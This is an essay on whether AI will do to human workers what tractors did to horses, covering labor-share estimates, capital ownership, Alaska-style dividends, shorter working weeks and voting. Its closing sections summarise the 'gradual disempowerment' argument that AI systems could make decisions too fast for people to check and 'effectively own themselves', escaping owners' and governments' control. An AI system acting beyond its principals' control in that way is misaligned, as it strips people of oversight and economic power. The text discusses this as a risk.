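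In *You are not a horse* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht asks where people spend the money that AI saves them. He argues that human labor would collapse only if no spending paid for any human work, even far up the supply chain, which he thinks is very unlikely. As factories made goods cheaper, Americans spent more on health care, education and restaurants, and services now make up about two thirds of consumer spending. Workers also receive a larger share of the value produced in services than in goods.

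Albrecht draws on Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, who expects richer people to spend more on "relational" goods, in which human connection is part of what they buy. The evidence includes a study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributed over 75 percent of the historical shift between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices. It also includes experiments in which people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others could not buy it. Exclusivity raised the value of human-made art by 44 percent and of AI-made art by 21 percent.

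The experiments are more relevant evidence than the historical shift. The shift shows that richer people want more services, but until recently most services came only from people, so we can't tell from it whether customers wanted the person or the result. Restrepo doubts that customers would still prefer people if the difference in quality were large enough. He asks whether anybody would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best therapists and was available at any time.

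Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford, thinks human services will probably not hold their share of spending. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he points out that the labor share falls toward zero in every standard model of growth with sufficiently advanced automation. Albrecht summarizes why he expects human services to be no exception. AI will keep inventing products that compete with them, so people who spend an evening at a concert will be giving up some better AI entertainment. The rich will also want to spend their money on beachfront land and other scarce things, and investment in ever cheaper machines can absorb a growing share of income. Trammell compares human services to the original Coca-Cola, which once had half of the American soda market. Its share fell below 20 percent as Diet Coke, energy drinks and sparkling water appeared, even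 though many people still liked it. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a joint interview with Imas and Trammell, the relational sector is the first candidate for what will stay scarce.

Albrecht replies to Trammell that if AI takes over 85 percent of the economy, and at least 30 percent of the remaining spending pays for human work, the labor share is at least 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5 percent. He calls this "the absolute lowest possible bound", but it holds only if both assumptions do. Trammell argues that the 15 percent would shrink, and AI could also lower the 30 percent by taking over work in the remaining sectors. If both percentages fell by half, the bound would be about 1.1 percent.

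Albrecht's threshold of zero is also wrong for a comparison with horses. Some were still working on farms in the late 1950s, so by his definition even horses did not collapse. Recreation also gave horses an equivalent of the service sector, which Albrecht says they lacked. Owners kept them because they liked them, which is close to the reason Imas expects people to stay in work.

He is right that a falling labor share can go with rising labor income if the economy grows fast enough. But if the labor share fell from 60 percent to 4.5 percent, output would have to rise about 13-fold to keep total labor income the same. That would take almost 90 years at 3 percent growth and about 27 years at 10 percent. If the share fell sooner, workers would be poorer in the meantime unless they had other income.

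### Evidence up to late 2026

Goldman Sachs's estimate of job losses treats AI as a partial substitute for workers. It combines an expected 15 percent gain in labor productivity with the historical relationship between such gains and job losses, so it assumes that AI will affect employment as earlier technologies did, which is the point in dispute. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* considers larger changes, but even its extreme scenario is far milder for workers than what happened to horses. In that scenario, AI makes American GDP 32 percent higher by 2030. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages elsewhere grow faster.

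A change may take time to show up in total employment. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that firms are more likely to pay to adopt AI when it can automate a whole job rather than one task. Farmers had a similar reason to wait for the general-purpose tractor. Imas adds that AI can cause layoffs by making workers more productive, if lower prices do not attract enough additional customers.

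The clearest warning comes from payroll data on young workers. Garicano cites *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that early-career employment was falling in jobs more exposed to AI. This resembles the early decline in horse breeding. But Garicano also cites a study of customer support agents in which less experienced agents gained the most from AI assistance. AI can therefore make beginners better at particular tasks and still reduce the number of jobs open to them.

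AI's abilities have changed faster than employment has. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Employers still have a reason to pay a person to check AI's work in fields where somebody has to be responsible for mistakes, such as radiology.

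## What people can own and decide that horses could not

Farmers decided how many horses to keep and what to feed them, and when they no longer needed horses, most of the horses disappeared. People can own property, vote, and decide for themselves whether to have children, so whether they live well does not depend only on whether anybody needs their work. A retired worker with a good pension, for example, does no paid work and may live better than before.

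### Why there are fewer horses

The economist Joshua Gans replied to Grey's video within weeks in *The ownership of the machines* (2014). He pointed out that horses were capital, not labor, so tractors replaced one kind of capital with another. He wrote that there are "just fewer" horses, and that the people who lost money were those who had invested in them.

Slaughter explains only part of the fall in horse numbers. Olmstead and Rhode cite a government study of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940. Federally inspected plants slaughtered about 19,000 of them, or 6 percent. The share rose later but never reached half. The true figures may be higher, because the study did not count animals killed elsewhere. Many farmers were fond of their old horses and kept them after buying a tractor, so numbers fell mainly because fewer were bred.

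Employers do not control the number of people as owners controlled the number of horses, so a collapse in the demand for labor would not shrink the population in the same way. But a farmer had to feed a horse he no longer needed or get rid of it, while an employer can stop paying a worker, who would then need another income to live on.

### The Iowa farm and its neighbors

Leontief illustrated this problem in his 1982 essay with the biblical story of Adam and Eve, who lived well in Paradise without working. If machines took humanity back there, nobody would have a job or receive wages. Until governments found new ways to distribute income, "everyone would starve in Paradise", because people would have no money to buy the plentiful food.

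The same essay gives a happier example, a prosperous Iowa farm. In the early 1930s the family worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses, and most of its income was in effect wages for that work. Fifty years later, machines did most of the work, and the family could take real vacations. At the going hourly rate, its labor was worth little more than before, and possibly less, but the family also owned the machines, and the income from them more than made up for this. Leontief called the change little more than bookkeeping, because the family received both kinds of income.

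Taylor objects that most of the family's neighbors had to leave farming. Agriculture employed 25 to 30 percent of American workers in the early 1930s and 2 or 3 percent by 1982. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that there would have been at least 956,000 more farms in 1960 without the tractor. The people who left could look for work in factories and offices, where employers still needed them. With AGI those jobs might be gone too, and only the families that owned machines would be in the position of Leontief's farmers.

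### Who would own the machines

Gans thinks workers might buy the robots themselves. He argues that a robot is worth more to a worker, who earns nothing without it, than to an employer, who can always hire a worker who has one. But in the simplest case, it is worth the same to both. Suppose a robot does a job worth $100 a day, and a worker who owns it keeps $60 of that. Owning the robot is then worth $60 a day to the worker. The employer gets $100 a day if it owns the robot and $40 if the worker does, so owning it is also worth $60 a day to the employer.

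A worker can outbid the employer for a robot if the worker and the robot together produce more than the robot alone. Gans's example is the washing machine, which usually ended up belonging to the person who had done the washing at home. A washing machine needs somebody to load it, but AI that can do a whole job by itself would not give the worker this advantage.

Readers of Gans's post also objected that a worker may be willing to pay for a robot but unable to afford one. One reader replied that workers could rent robots or pay in installments. That works only if the robot earns more than the payments, and its earnings will fall as other people buy robots that do the same job.

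Most people have little to invest. Brynjolfsson and McAfee stress that people, unlike horses, can own capital, but they also quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorest half of a population generally owns little more than 5 percent of its wealth. Worldwide, the poorest half of adults held 2 percent of wealth in 2025 and the richest tenth held three quarters, according to *Global Economic Inequality*, a chapter of the World Inequality Report 2026. In early 2026, the poorest half of US households owned 1.1 percent of corporate shares and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. If profits from AI go to shareholders, these households will receive almost none of them.

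### A shared dividend

Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest a "robot dividend" that would give everybody part of the income from machines. Their model is Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests some of the state's oil revenue and makes a yearly payment to most residents. Alaskans approved the fund by two to one, and in 2014 each eligible resident received $1,884.

The size of the payment depends heavily on politics. It was more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The 2025 payment of $1,000 was the smallest ever after inflation, according to KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD*, and the governor had wanted about $3,600 for 2026. Since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years (Juneau Empire, *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025).

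Even a generous payment from this fund would not replace a wage. The fund holds $91 billion, or about $133,000 for each of the roughly 685,000 people who receive the dividend. If it paid them 5 percent of its value each year, each would get about $6,600. The state also uses the fund to pay for more than half of its operations.

Proposals to give the public shares in AI companies have the same difficulty with size. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public half of the largest American AI companies. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports an estimate that the resulting fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could initially pay everybody $1,000 a year. OpenAI has discussed a smaller version, in which each big AI company would contribute 5 percent of its shares, according to Quartz (2026). On the same assumptions,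 a 5 percent stake in the companies covered by the Sanders bill would pay each person about $100 a year.

A payment of $20,000 a year would require a fund twenty times as large as the one Sanders proposes. A fund that large could become realistic if AI took over most of the economy, because the companies would then be worth far more. The public would need to acquire its stake before then or be able to tax the companies afterward.

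Gans expects business to support redistribution because people, unlike horses, are also customers. But owners as a group don't gain by paying for their own sales. Suppose the government taxes them $1 and gives it to somebody who spends it on goods that cost them 40 cents to make. The owners get their dollar back but have given away 40 cents' worth of goods. They would be better off without the tax, unless their machines would otherwise stand idle. Large-scale redistribution would therefore probably depend on voters.

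### Voting and revolt

Leontief thought voters would act. "Human beings are not horses; they can reason," he wrote in 1979, adding that in a democracy they can vote. In the 1983 newsletter he wrote that because "horses don't vote", farmers could get rid of them without causing a political problem.

In 1979, Leontief proposed sharing out both work and income. The normal working week would become shorter, and the government would expand programs such as Social Security and unemployment benefits to support family incomes. Some European countries already paid a supplement to people who worked less than normal hours. Leontief opposed favoring methods that use more labor, because he thought slower technical progress would do more harm than the unemployment.

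OpenAI proposed a similar combination in April 2026, including a 32-hour week, a public wealth fund and possible taxes on automated labor, according to The Next Web (2026). Shorter hours can help as long as a fair amount of work is left. If the demand for labor falls by a quarter, a 40-hour week can become a 30-hour week without job losses, but after a 95 percent fall everybody would work two hours a week and need nearly all their income from sources other than work.

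Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that voters already decide the minimum wage and could restrict technologies that destroy jobs. They also argue that people can revolt if governments ignore them, and cite the Occupy Wall Street movement and the protests against austerity in Greece as recent examples. These examples show that people will protest, but they are weaker evidence that protest works, because neither movement won its main demands.

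### If governments no longer need people

People may owe some of their political power to their usefulness as workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments have served their citizens largely because they needed them. A state that depended on taxes, skilled workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, and they can refuse orders.

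AI could remove each of these reasons. Governments could tax AI companies instead of workers, and replace officials, police and soldiers with AI systems. With better surveillance, they might also stop a revolt before it spread. Elections could continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring the result or limiting people's rights. If this is correct, voting and revolt are weaker safeguards than Leontief or Brynjolfsson and McAfee supposed, because people could lose them along with their work.

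Kulveit and colleagues also see a danger in redistribution. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to want them to prosper. If it instead pays them an income from AI, they depend on it, and it can threaten to stop the payments. A shared dividend would keep people from starving in Paradise, but it would also make it more important for them to keep control of the government.

Their main real-world evidence comes from rentier states, which live mostly on income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison and adds that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for free schooling and health care. But Saudi citizens cannot vote for a national government, so Saudi Arabia is a better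 example of people living fairly well without political power than of people abandoned by their state.

Saudi Arabia was already a monarchy before it had oil, so its history doesn't show that a democracy would stop listening to its citizens once it could do without their taxes. Venezuela did lose its democracy, though oil was only one of the causes. Some evidence points the other way. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes, and Alaska's lawmakers still try to please voters even though the state gets much of its money from its fund. But retired people live in countries that still depend on workers, and Alaska needs its residents' labor and has to obey federal law. Nobody has yet seen how a democracy behaves when it needs hardly any of its citizens to work.

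This uncertainty is a reason to act early. *Token Taxes* argues that governments should pass taxes on AI while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens. People could also use their votes to slow AI down. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. Kulveit and colleagues do argue that it would be hard to interrupt, because countries are competing with each other over AI and the companies that profit from it can lobby against restrictions.

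Ownership and votes will protect people only if people stay in control of AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make more and more decisions about investment and hiring, too quickly and on too large a scale for people to check. Some systems might even "effectively own themselves". Shareholders could then still legally own a company without being able to direct it or collect its profits, and a government might be unable to tax it. Farmers did not have this problem when tractors replaced horses, because tractors could not make decisions about the farm.
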